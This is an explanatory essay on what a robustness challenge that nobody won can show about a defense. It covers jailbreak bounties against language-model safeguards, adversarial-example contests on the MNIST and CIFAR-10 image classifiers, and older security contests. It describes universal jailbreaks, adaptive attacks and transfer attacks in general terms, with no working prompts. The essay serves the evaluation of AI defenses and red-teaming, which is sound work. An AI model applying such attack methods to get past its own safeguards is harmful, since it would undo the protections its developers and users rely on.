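# What an Unbroken Public Robustness Challenge Can Establish About a Defense

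## What is a public robustness challenge, and when does it count as unbroken?

A public robustness challenge is an open invitation to attack a machine-learning system under published rules. The organizers, usually the people who built the system, claim that it resists attack, state which result would count as a break, and often offer money to whoever achieves it. Researchers ran such challenges on image classifiers from 2017, and AI companies later ran them on the safeguards of language models. If a challenge ends without a break, the organizers can cite this as evidence that the system is robust. How strong that evidence is depends heavily on the rules, and people use the word "unbroken" for several different outcomes.

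### Attacks and defenses

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. For example, an attacker might slightly change the pixels of a bird photograph so that a classifier that sorts photographs into birds and bicycles answers "bicycle", though everyone still sees a bird. The bird-or-bicycle task comes from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a contest. Its definition also covers rotated photographs and ordinary ones found by trial and error, as long as people agree on what they show and the classifier gets them wrong.

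A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output that its safeguards should block. For example, a restaurant's chatbot that has been told to keep the soup recipe secret might refuse a plain request but reveal the recipe when a customer asks in a different way. Developers worry more about a method that keeps working than about a single leak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. They focus on these jailbreaks because a non-expert attempting a long technical process needs many answers and cannot check whether each one is right.

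A defense is a model or safeguard that someone claims can resist deliberate attack. It may be an image classifier that has had special training, or a separate filter that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The claim is only definite if it comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a bird with one of a bicycle, and the classifier would be correct to answer "bicycle".

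The threat model also determines which attacks count. Carlini and colleagues describe a defense that claims to resist changes up to a certain total size, summed over the whole image. An attack that succeeds under a different limit, such as a cap on the change to any single pixel, reveals something useful about the defense but doesn't break it, because its builders never claimed it would resist that attack.

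Challenges differ most in what they assume the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how each change to the input affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores for each possible answer or only the final answer. A defense that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, but a defense that withstands every black-box attacker may still fail against a white-box one.

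An adaptive attack is an attack designed for the particular defense under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) further specifies that the attacker builds the attack after the defense is complete, uses knowledge of how it works, and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defense, earlier attacks no longer count as adaptive, and someone has to attack the new version.

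Developers have a poor record of testing their own defenses this way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defenses that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve defenses for language models, most of them with success rates above 90 percent. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the twelve. Developers who cannot break their own defense therefore have good reason to ask outsiders to try.

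### The parts of a challenge

The rules of public robustness challenges can differ greatly, as they do between the contest Brown and colleagues proposed and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which offered a reward for a universal jailbreak of the company's biological safeguards.

| Part | Brown and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| System offered | Image classifiers that answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex Desktop application |
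| Access | Code and trained model open to attackers | Use of the model, for vetted applicants and invitees |
| Win condition | One image that all human judges label one way and the classifier confidently labels the other | One prompt that gets answers to all five safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation |
| Prize | Half the pool for the first defense to last; small prizes for attackers who break one | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak; possible smaller awards for partial wins |
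| Duration | 90 days for each defense in contention | About three months, from late April to late July 2026 |
| Reporting | Publication of all submitted attack images every week | A non-disclosure agreement over all prompts, outputs and findings |

The exact system matters because a result applies only to the version and setting tested. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program, doubled the reward to $50,000, and announced that only GPT-5.6 would remain in scope after July 27. Results from before and after that date therefore concern different models. There can also be disputes about what counts as part of the system. Sharma and colleagues set aside one apparent universal jailbreak in Anthropic's bounty because they traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, not the filters under test.

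Access includes the feedback that attackers get. Attackers can improve on their attempts if they learn which ones came close, but they have to guess if they get only a refusal. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran a challenge on the MNIST set of handwritten digits and sent entrants the model's prediction for every image they submitted. Other things equal, a defense's survival is more impressive when attackers had this kind of feedback.

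The win condition defines what counts as a break, and small changes in its wording can reverse the outcome. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that cleared all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team that cleared them with several prompts. A team that used a different prompt for each question could have broken the defense under the second condition but not the first. Someone must also judge whether an entry meets the condition. In the 2025 public demo of Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), four entrants cleared every question, but the Anthropic team ruled that only one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

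The prize and the duration affect how hard people try, but neither measures how much work they did. A challenge can stay open for ninety days without anyone working on it. Some organizers therefore estimate red-teaming hours, the time that people spent attacking the defense. Red teaming is a structured effort to find a system's flaws by attacking it. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, estimated the hours from usage logs and calibrated the estimate against what participants reported about their own hours.

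Reporting rules determine what outsiders can learn. Brown and colleagues proposed weekly publication, which would let anyone inspect the attacks and check the verdicts. The public has to depend on the company's account when participants are bound by a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's bounty is public in a limited sense. Its rules are published and applications are open, but OpenAI selects the entrants and the findings are confidential.

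### Three results that people call "unbroken"

In the strict sense, a defense is unbroken if no reported attack met the win condition while the challenge ran. Three invented cases show how much results described as "unbroken" can differ.

Suppose a museum offers a prize to anyone who can make its chatbot reveal the answers to all ten questions of a children's quiz with one prompt. Two hundred people try, and the best prompt reveals nine. Nobody has met the condition for the prize, so the museum can truthfully call the chatbot unbroken, even though a visitor who wanted only the answer to question four may well have got it. In Anthropic's earlier bounty, attackers likewise extracted some of the forbidden information, but no report met the full condition.

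In the next case, the challenge has a score but no set point at which the defense counts as broken. A classifier labels 1,000 photographs of apples and pears and gets 980 right. The organizers let anyone alter the photographs within a small limit and rank the entries by how far they lower the score. The best entry causes 70 new errors, leaving 910 right, and the organizers announce that the model held. Under the rule that Brown and colleagues proposed, one confident error is enough to break a classifier, so any one of those 70 could have broken this one. In the MNIST challenge, too, the score fell but stayed high. Such a contest can be called "unbroken" only if the organizers named a failing score in advance.

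The number that matters here is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within the permitted limits. For a model *f*, and an input *x* with correct label *y*, the worst-case version is

$$R = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\,f(x') = y \ \text{for every permitted alteration } x' \text{ of } x\,\right].$$

A contest cannot measure *R* exactly, because nobody can try every alteration. Each entry tries only one alteration per photograph, so the accuracy it leaves is always at least *R*. The winning score is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A later attack, or a combination of existing entries, can lower that bound but not raise it. Suppose the defense still got 930 photographs right against the runner-up, but 20 of the ones it got wrong had survived the winning entry. An attacker who picks the better alteration for each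 photograph then leaves only 890 right, 20 fewer than the winning entry left. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend scoring a group of attacks this way, photograph by photograph.

In the last case, a company puts a spam filter online with an address for reports and offers no prize. Six months pass without a report. Many skilled people may have tried and failed, nobody may have tried, or somebody may have got through and kept the method for later use. The company has no record of how many attempts people made or how many hours they spent, so it cannot tell which happened. A press release could describe all three results in the same words, but this one is the weakest.

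### One break against many failures

A claim of robustness covers every attack that the threat model permits, including those that nobody has thought of. One valid break refutes the claim, but no number of failed attacks rules out the possibility that the next one will work. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can observe that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but no observation shows that it is secure, because it may have a weakness that nobody has found. Herley reports using a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not prove that such passwords are safe.

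Whether one break refutes a claim depends on what was claimed. A single misclassified photograph refutes the claim that no permitted change fools the classifier. Refuting the claim that the classifier keeps at least 90 percent accuracy under attack takes an attack that pushes accuracy below 90 percent.

Herley's argument also applies to skeptics. If someone predicts that a defense will fall but doesn't name a date, no period of survival can refute the prediction. A challenge avoids both problems by narrowing the question to whether anyone will report a break of this version, under these rules, within 90 days. Events can settle that question either way. The problem comes when people treat the result as evidence of whether the defense will ever fall.

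Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it fail. Deliberate attackers do better because they search for the failure. If they search well and find none, that is stronger evidence of robustness than a clean run of random tests.

### What survival might support

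The strongest claim someone could draw from an unbroken challenge is that no attack exists. For an image classifier with a precise limit on permitted changes, this claim is mathematical and could in principle be proved. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, judge that such formal proofs need more research before they are practical for today's large models. For language models, they cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behavior, some prompt can trigger it, and another suggesting that a model-based detector could not stop every impermissible output. A challenge cannot establish the absence of attacks in either setting, and for language models these findings give reason to doubt that no attack exists.

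A more modest claim is that an attack is hard to find. This is often enough for a defender, since an attacker who gives up does no more harm than one who could never have succeeded. Vassilev and colleagues accept that adversarial testing can help here, by closing off many routes and raising the difficulty beyond what would-be attackers can or will overcome. But the claim needs to specify how hard, in a unit such as computation. Nasr and colleagues contrast cryptography, where a break may require more computation than current technology can deliver, with a defense that a cluster of processors can break in a day. Both would survive a contest whose entrants had only an afternoon to work on it.

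An unbroken challenge shows only that nobody reported a qualifying attack. Even saying that the participants didn't find one goes slightly further than the record. To judge from the record how hard the defense is to break, a reader needs a rough idea of the detection probability, which is the chance that the challenge would have produced a reported break if the defense was breakable. Skilled attackers with good access, enough time and a reason to report raise this probability. It is close to zero for an unadvertised web page with no prize, so six months without a reported break is about what one would expect there whether the defense was strong or weak.

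## Why do security researchers distrust contests that nobody won?

Security companies offered prizes for breaking their products long before AI companies did, and people have argued for almost as long about what an unclaimed prize shows. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who then headed the firm Counterpane Systems, argued against these contests in a short essay in his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 1998). He wrote that a product that has survived a contest is not obviously more trustworthy than one that never went through a contest. The product may well be secure, as sponsors conclude when nobody wins the prize, but the contest gives a buyer little reason to think so.

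### Schneier's three complaints

Schneier's first complaint is that the rules are unfair. Cryptanalysts, who look for weaknesses in encryption, normally assume that an attacker knows everything except the secret key. They also count any weakness that shows the encryption is weaker than its designers claimed, even if it is useless in practice. Contest organizers tend to give attackers less information and count fewer kinds of results. Jaws Technologies, for example, published an encrypted file without explaining its algorithm and offered a prize to anyone who could recover the text. Few academic cryptanalysts will reconstruct a hidden algorithm from a product, because the work is tedious and most lack the skills. A weak algorithm can therefore stay in use for years. Schneier lists six such algorithms, including the cipher on DVDs, that researchers broke within months of learning how they worked.

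Schneier's best evidence is a contest for an encryption algorithm called FEAL. In the mid-1980s its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize for the original text. Nobody ever won, but cryptographers went on to break FEAL repeatedly, by several different methods, and Schneier reports that everyone now agrees it was badly flawed. This case proves that a weak system can survive a contest, though not how often contests miss a serious flaw.

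He also complains that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest but all try the same ideas, the product gets little more scrutiny than one person could give it in 100 hours, even though the total is 1,000 hours. If none of them is competent, it gets almost none. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, had made a similar point two years earlier in Cipher (1996), a computer security newsletter. He imagined someone testing a calculator with 10,000 sums, 9,000 of which add zero to something, so that most of the tests repeat each other.

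The last complaint is about money. Schneier takes $125 an hour as a conservative price for a competent cryptanalyst in 1998, and asks how much work a prize would buy. A prize of $10,000 covers 80 hours, or two weeks. That assumes the analyst is sure to collect, which is never true. The analyst may find nothing, somebody else may get there first, or the company may refuse to pay. If *p* is the probability of collecting a prize *P*, and *r* is the hourly rate, then the work pays for itself only up to

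$$h = \frac{pP}{r}$$

hours. The table applies this to Schneier's three prizes, with a one-in-ten chance of collecting as an illustration.

| Prize | Hours covered if payment is certain | Hours covered at a one-in-ten chance | Schneier's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 80 | 8 | Too little time even to get through the code |
| $100,000 | 800 | 80 | Perhaps worth a look, but not a thorough job |
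| $1,000,000 | 8,000 | 800 | Starts to be interesting, but few companies can afford it |

This arithmetic explains why professionals who charge by the hour might stay away. It applies less to students, hobbyists and people who want the fame of winning, and Schneier lists prestige and boredom among the reasons people attack things. He thinks good analysts can usually satisfy those motives better elsewhere, for example by publishing a paper on a widely used system. That is plausible when the target is an obscure company's firewall, but less so when it is famous enough that breaking it would establish someone's reputation.

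### Breaks that nobody hears about

Someone may also break the defense and not report it. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, a reply to Schneier on the Cypherpunks mailing list, proposed this as a fourth complaint. Its writer expected that at least some of those able to win would wait until the product was on sale and then use what they had learned, because that would often pay far better than the prize. Schneier made a similar point in his own essay. If he offered $10,000 to anyone who could steal a book from his house, a burglar might get in, look around, and decide to come back when there was something more valuable to take.

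Spafford listed several other reasons a break might go unrecorded. Participants may not recognize a flaw when they trigger one, or may fear legal trouble if they draw attention to themselves. The company may fail to notice an intrusion, or may notice it and decide that it doesn't meet a narrow definition of success. It may also keep an embarrassing result secret, and outsiders would have trouble proving that it had. Each of these lowers the detection probability, even if the attackers are excellent.

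In 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry group, put six technologies up for attack and offered $10,000 to anyone who could strip its copy protection from sample songs. Craver, Wu and colleagues took part, and their paper *Reading Between the Lines* (2001) reports that entrants got no documentation and no direct access to the software that embedded or detected the protective marks. According to Schneier's *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied* (2001), researchers from Princeton, Rice and Xerox claimed to have broken four of the six technologies, while SDMI conceded only two. Anyone who relied on SDMI's count would have thought that two more had held. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reports that when the researchers prepared to present their findings, a lawyer for SDMI warned that disclosing what they had learned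 in the challenge could expose them to legal action. A researcher who had foreseen such a warning might have decided not to enter.

Spafford thought contests could also do harm by giving would-be intruders free practice and an excuse if they are later caught attacking the real system. He wanted customers to prefer a company that used established testing methods and hired independent experts to examine its code over one that left a product on the internet for six months, offered a backpack and some money as a prize, and then announced that nobody had claimed it.

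Several people who ran such programs replied in the same issue of Cipher, and they conceded a surprising amount. Sameer Parekh of Community ConneXion agreed with most of what Spafford had written, but said that his company's challenges were meant to show that products were insecure, which takes only one success. Netscape's representative described its bug bounty as a reward for users who found errors the company had missed, and denied treating unclaimed rewards as proof of anything. Jon Wiederspan, who spoke for a $10,000 contest to break into a Macintosh web server, said that the contest "was never intended as proof of the security of the system" but was meant to make people aware that Macintosh servers had security options. He wrote that the testing was already complete and that the organizers would not have risked the money otherwise.

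Wiederspan's last remark suggests that a prize could also count as evidence in a different way, by showing that the organizers, who know the product best, believe in it. But the offer is weak evidence of that because it is cheap to make. If the organizers privately put the chance of losing $10,000 at one in five, the offer costs them $2,000 on average, which is a reasonable price for publicity. A larger prize would be stronger evidence of their confidence, though it still wouldn't show that their confidence was justified.

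### Telegram's encryption contests

The messaging company Telegram later ran two contests that show how much the rules can leave out. Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ* limited the contest to whether an internet provider, or anyone else who intercepts traffic, could decrypt a user's messages. Entrants received the app's source code, a detailed description of the encryption, and a live log of all traffic to and from an account named Paul. Every day Paul sent another account a message containing a secret email address. To win $200,000, someone had to recover the address and email it an explanation of the attack.

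By Schneier's standards, Telegram's contest was fairer than one with a hidden algorithm, but its rules still left out an important attacker, Telegram's own server. Entrants could send altered data to the server but couldn't take its place, and Telegram put off providing tools for more complicated interference until a later round. Only the two people talking were supposed to be able to read the app's "secret chats", so the encryption had to keep out the server too.

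Within days a Russian programmer found a flaw in exactly that place. Telegram paid the programmer $100,000 and acknowledged in *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future* (2013) that whoever controlled the server could have exploited the flaw. The company added that the discovery would not have won the contest, since it didn't help an outsider decrypt Paul's traffic, and that the danger had remained theoretical because Telegram had always controlled the server. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda is harsher in *The Most Backdoor-Looking Bug I've Ever Seen*, where he explains that the flaw would have let the server read secret chats without either user being able to tell, and calls the original version completely broken. The contest still ended without a winner, so someone who heard only that result would not have learned of the most serious problem reported while it was running.

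Telegram improved the rules for its next contest, announcing that entrants could act as the server, and raised the prize to $300,000. Nobody had won by February 2015. Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends* (2015) then described a way for anyone to obtain the key, to show that the task had been real, and cited the contests among its reasons for trusting secret chats more than many alternatives. This answered the suspicion that the contest was a trick, but it didn't show how many people had worked on it or how well.

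That spring, Jakobsen and Orlandi of Aarhus University audited the app's source code. In *On the CCA (in)security of MTProto*, they reported that the encryption failed a standard definition of security, because an attacker could change an encrypted message into a different one that still decrypted to the same text. They stressed that the weakness was theoretical and that they saw no way to read messages with it. Their result therefore didn't contradict the contest and would not have won the prize. Schneier said contests ignore partial results of this kind, but a cryptographer choosing an encryption scheme would still want to know about this one, since schemes without the weakness were available and at least as efficient.

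Telegram says its first contest, along with its decision to publish the code and specification, led to the report of the server flaw. Inviting attacks helped the company find and fix a real problem, but outsiders learned little from the fact that nobody won the main prize.

### A proposal for better contests

If the problem lies in how companies run contests, better rules might fix it. Lie and Satyanarayanan (2007), in *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, accept Schneier's and Spafford's complaints as criticisms of existing practice, not of contests in general. They want engineers to compare security products numerically, as civil engineers compare the strength of materials. Because malicious intent is hard to simulate in a laboratory, they propose public challenges run by an independent organization.

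A company that wants a certificate would submit its product and specify a scenario, a reward and a period. The scenario combines a win condition with a threat model, and it should resemble a situation that a real attacker would face. The certifying organization's own experts then audit the product. If they find a flaw, the process stops. Otherwise the organization opens the product to public attack. It pays the first person who succeeds or, if nobody does, issues a certificate that states the scenario, the reward and the period. The certificate expires, probably after a few years, because attack methods improve. To renew it, the company has to repeat the audit and the challenge.

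The funding is meant to keep the certifier honest. The company pays a fee that is smaller than the reward, and the certifier covers the difference if someone wins. With a $500,000 reward and a $50,000 fee, the certifier loses money if more than one in ten of the products it puts up for attack are broken, leaving aside other costs and income. If it catches a flaw in the audit, it keeps the fee and pays no reward, so it has a strong reason to look for flaws there. Lie and Satyanarayanan compare this to insurance. They also foresee a similar kind of fraud, in which a company hides a flaw in its product, tells an accomplice about it, and splits the reward. To counter this, they propose letting companies offer large rewards only after building a record of strong products.

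This design answers several old complaints. An outside body judges the entries, the scenario has to be realistic, and rewards can be large enough to interest professionals. Lie and Satyanarayanan argue that attackers who aren't colluding will report quickly for fear that a rival will claim the reward first. That answers part of the Cypherpunks objection, but an attacker who expects to earn more from the break than from the reward may still keep it secret.

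The certificate's weak point is its numbers. Lie and Satyanarayanan think a larger reward and a longer period clearly indicate stronger security, but admit that they don't know the exact relationship. They think a product that survives ten months is probably not ten times as secure as one that survives one month, and they doubt that a $1 million reward would attract ten times as many attackers as a $100,000 reward. They hoped game theory would supply the relationship, but it would only predict how much effort a given reward and period should attract. The certificate wouldn't record how much effort the contest actually attracted, so Schneier's complaint about uncontrolled analysis would still apply.

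### The lock in Bramah's window

A much older contest shows most clearly the gap between how long a challenge stands and how much effort goes into beating it. The London locksmith Joseph Bramah displayed a padlock in his shop window with a sign offering 200 guineas to anyone who could open it without a key. Linda Hall Library's *Alfred Charles Hobbs* (2021) dates the lock to 1790, while the Science Museum Group's *Bramah padlock and key* gives 1801. The challenge had therefore stood for either sixty-one or about fifty years when the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851.

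Hobbs opened it that August. Linda Hall Library reports that he needed 51 hours of work over 16 days and very specialized tools. He also had unusually good access. According to Mental Floss' *The Man Who Picked Victorian London's Unpickable Lock*, the Bramah company let him work on the lock in a room above its shop for a month, and he fitted an iron cover over it so that nobody could interfere between sessions.

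The lock had survived for decades before someone opened it with 51 hours of skilled work. UK Bump Keys, a seller of lock-picking tools and so not an ideal authority on the history, says that only one person had attempted the challenge before 1851, and failed. If that is right, the lock's long record showed mainly that hardly anybody had tried. Outside the contest, people were claiming in print by 1817 that a patient, methodical picker could open Bramah's locks, and the firm changed its design in response.

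Hobbs's motives also complicate Schneier's point about prizes. Hobbs represented a New York lock company that wanted to sell in Britain, and defeating the most famous lock in London was excellent advertising. The 200-guinea prize had been open to anyone for half a century, but it took a separate commercial motive to bring in a capable attacker.

### Targets that people study for years

The researchers who dismiss most contests accept long survival as evidence in some cases. Schneier makes exceptions for the RSA challenges and the competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and Lie and Satyanarayanan cite the AES competition and the RSA factoring challenge as useful public evaluations.

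RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. Starting in 1991, the company behind RSA published a list of such numbers, from 100 digits to more than 600, and offered prizes for factoring them. Researchers have factored many of the smaller ones. Those successes show that capable people were working on the problem and how the difficulty grew with the length of the number, which makes the failures to factor the larger ones informative. Bramah displayed only one lock, so until Hobbs opened it, nobody could tell whether it was slightly or far too difficult for the people trying.

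Schneier argues that mathematicians and computer scientists already wanted to factor large numbers, and that the challenges drew attention to work they would have done without the prizes. Later events support him. The company withdrew the prizes in 2007, but researchers kept factoring numbers on the list, including one of 250 digits in 2020.

In the AES competition, NIST asked for cipher designs in 1997, and cryptographers examined fifteen candidates in public before the agency chose one in 2000. Everyone had the full specifications. Any weakness could count against a candidate, even one that nobody could exploit, and an analyst who found one could publish a paper on it even if it didn't break the cipher. Rival teams had an additional reason to examine each other's work closely. Schneier's team, which had entered a cipher called Twofish, offered $10,000 for the best criticism from anyone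 outside the team, with no fixed definition of a win. A contest on those terms pays for the best attack available, so it can yield information even if nobody breaks anything.

Schneier concludes that trust in a system should depend on how much analysis it has had, not on whether it has been through a contest. That is a better rule than counting months, but it doesn't guarantee security. SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, used a method that cryptographers had been studying since 2011. In 2017 it entered a later NIST competition that, like the AES one, had open specifications, expert attackers and credit for partial results. In July 2022 NIST kept it under consideration for another round. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two mathematicians in Belgium, published an attack that recovered a key for one of the proposed versions in about an hour on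 a single processor core.

Experts had studied SIKE for eleven years, so unlike Bramah's lock, it had not survived through neglect. But the problem it relied on was much newer than factoring, and fewer people had worked on it. The attack that broke SIKE used a 1997 theorem from a branch of mathematics that most of its analysts had not thought to apply. Like Spafford's imagined tester, who kept adding zero, they had largely worked on other approaches, and their extra hours did little to rule out the attack that worked.

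## What did the image challenges that held show?

SIKE appeared sound until a single paper broke it. Two challenges that Aleksander Madry's group at MIT opened in 2017 are easier to interpret. Researchers attacked one network that reads handwritten digits and another that sorts small color photographs, and the group published how accurate each network remained under the leading attacks. Attackers could fool both networks on some images from the start, but accuracy soon almost stopped falling, at levels close to those the group had first reported.

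### The rules of the MNIST challenge

The MNIST test set has 10,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with pixel brightness between 0 and 1. Madry and colleagues let attackers change every pixel by up to 0.3 in either direction, which is a large change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper the defense comes from, points out that an attacker who could change pixels by more than 0.5 could turn every digit into the same flat gray, so no classifier could tell them apart.

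Each entry was an altered copy of the whole test set. The organizers checked that it stayed within the limit, ran their network on it, and put it on a public leaderboard if it beat every earlier entry. They might also list an entry that did worse if it used a new type of attack.

From June to October 2017, attackers had the training code and the network's design but not its weights, the numbers a network learns in training. The organizers published a digital fingerprint of the weights file in advance so that anyone could later check they hadn't swapped in a different network. They had planned to release the weights after about two months, but they extended the deadline to October 15 because interest was growing, and released the file four days after the deadline. In November they opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks on the same network, and accepted entries until May 2022.

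The stated goal was to find alterations that would leave the network with "only a low accuracy", but the organizers never said how low. People who say the network held therefore mean only that its accuracy stayed high.

### Adversarial training

The group made the network robust through adversarial training, which means training it on attacked images. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Adversarial training tries to reduce the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

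$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for an image with correct label *y*, *L* for the loss, and *S* for the set of permitted alterations. On MNIST, *S* contains every alteration *δ* that changes no pixel by more than 0.3. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the alteration that raises the network's loss the most. The minimum outside is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that alteration. In practice, the training program alternates between the two problems. It attacks a batch of training images, adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered versions, and then attacks the next batch, since alterations that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

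If the loss were small enough under the worst permitted alteration of every image, no permitted attack could succeed on those images. Finding that alteration is usually too hard, so the group approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is a standard search that changes the pixels in small steps, each meant to raise the loss, while staying within the permitted range.

PGD can stop at an alteration that is more harmful than similar ones but not the most harmful overall. To see how much this mattered, Madry and colleagues took five images from each collection and ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended at many different alterations, but the losses were very similar, with no outliers. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients (the directions in which the loss rises fastest) would do much better than PGD. They accepted that an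 isolated, far more harmful alteration might still exist. The white-box leaderboard later tested this conjecture.

A classifier's robustness depends greatly on the attack used in training. In one of the group's experiments, a photograph classifier trained against a simple one-step attack was 95.1 percent accurate against that attack and 0.0 percent accurate against PGD. A contest that allowed only one-step attacks would have made this classifier look highly robust.

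The digit network withstood both. With ordinary training, the same design read 99.2 percent of the digits correctly without an attack, but only 6.4 percent after the one-step attack. With adversarial training, it read 98.8 percent correctly without an attack, 95.6 percent after the one-step attack, and 89.3 percent after the group's strongest PGD attack.

MNIST also suits this defense unusually well. The group examined the trained network and found that its first layer had learned to apply a threshold to the pixels, much like rounding them to black or white. Most pixels in a digit are already close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). An attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so a cutoff between those values can undo much of the effect of the attacker's changes.

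### How far attackers got on MNIST

While the weights were secret, entrants relied on transfer, altering images to fool a network of their own in the hope that the secret one would make the same mistakes. The organizers started the leaderboard with four standard attacks, the best of which reduced accuracy to 96.08 percent. Florian Tramèr, who later led the work that got past thirteen published defenses, lowered this to 93.54 percent within about a week. The best entry, in late September, lowered it to 92.76 percent, or 9,276 of 10,000 images. If the secret network was as accurate without an attack as the one in the paper, it would have classified about 9,880 images correctly, so the best black-box attack caused about 600 new errors.

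Using the model's weights, the organizers ran PGD with fifty restarts per image, and the model still correctly classified 8,962 images, or 89.62 percent. Outsiders improved on this attack over almost four years. By early 2019 the best of them had lowered the count to 8,806, which is 156 fewer than after the organizers' first attempt. Over the next two and a half years, they lowered it by only six more. The last record, set in August 2021, left 88.00 percent correctly classified, and nobody beat it before entries closed.

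The outsiders' total gain was therefore 162 images. The network still correctly read about eight in nine of the digits it would have read correctly without an attack. This strongly supports the group's conjecture about PGD, since a much better attack that used only gradients would have lowered the score sharply.

The true robust accuracy is probably a little below 88.00 percent, because the leaderboard doesn't combine entries image by image. Tianhang Zheng, one of the most successful entrants, submitted an attack that reduced accuracy to 88.79 percent, and later a version that merged runs with different settings and reduced it to 88.56 percent. Merging several people's entries might lower the score further.

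### The CIFAR-10 challenge

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) opened the second challenge in July 2017 under nearly identical rules. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, such as birds, trucks and ships. Attackers could change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is proportionally about a tenth of the MNIST limit.

The network lost far more accuracy anyway. A similar network in the group's paper classified 87.3 percent of the photographs correctly without an attack. The best black-box attack on the leaderboard reduced the challenge network's accuracy to 63.39 percent. In December 2017 the organizers released the weights and listed a white-box attack that reduced it to 47.04 percent. By August 2018 outsiders had lowered this to 44.71 percent, a difference of 233 photographs. That was still the record in February 2019, when *There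 Are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) reported on both leaderboards.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also ran an experiment that separates two kinds of secrecy. They ignored the published weights and treated each network as a black box, but allowed themselves up to 5,000 queries per image. The transfer attacks on the leaderboards had made no queries. The table gives the number of test images, out of 10,000, that each network still classified correctly.

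| Condition | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (networks in the group's paper) | 9,880 | 8,730 |
| Best black-box entry on the 2017 leaderboard | 9,276 | 6,339 |
| Black-box attack with up to 5,000 queries per image, 2019 | 9,147 | 4,716 |
| Organizers' first white-box attacks, late 2017 | 8,962 | 4,704 |
| Best white-box entry | 8,800 (August 2021) | 4,471 (August 2018) |

The CIFAR-10 network was not secure, since attackers could fool it on almost half of the photographs it would otherwise have classified correctly. But the group's estimate of its weakness held up. Their paper reported 45.8 percent accuracy under their strongest attack, and the best outside attack on the challenge network reduced accuracy to about one point below that. On MNIST the difference was also about one point. The published estimates for most of the language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues bypassed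 were far less accurate.

Researchers have since built much better networks for CIFAR-10. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image-classifier defenses, tests entries with a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks and lowers an entry's score if someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026, the best network on it had 93.68 percent accuracy without an attack and 73.71 percent under attacks that stayed within the 2017 challenge's limit. Attackers can therefore still fool it on about a fifth of the photographs it otherwise gets right. The network dates from 2024, and its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images.

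RobustBench also lists a network from the Madry group's paper, with 44.04 percent accuracy under attack. That is within a point of the 2018 challenge record, although the attacks are newer. Other published defenses did much worse, and four had less than 2 percent accuracy.

### Why the white-box plateau is better evidence

The secret networks looked stronger than they were. Once the organizers could use the weights, a standard attack caused 314 more errors on MNIST than the best black-box entry had, and 1,635 more on CIFAR-10. The results available in October 2017 put the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack at 63 percent, but the tools to bring it below 50 percent already existed.

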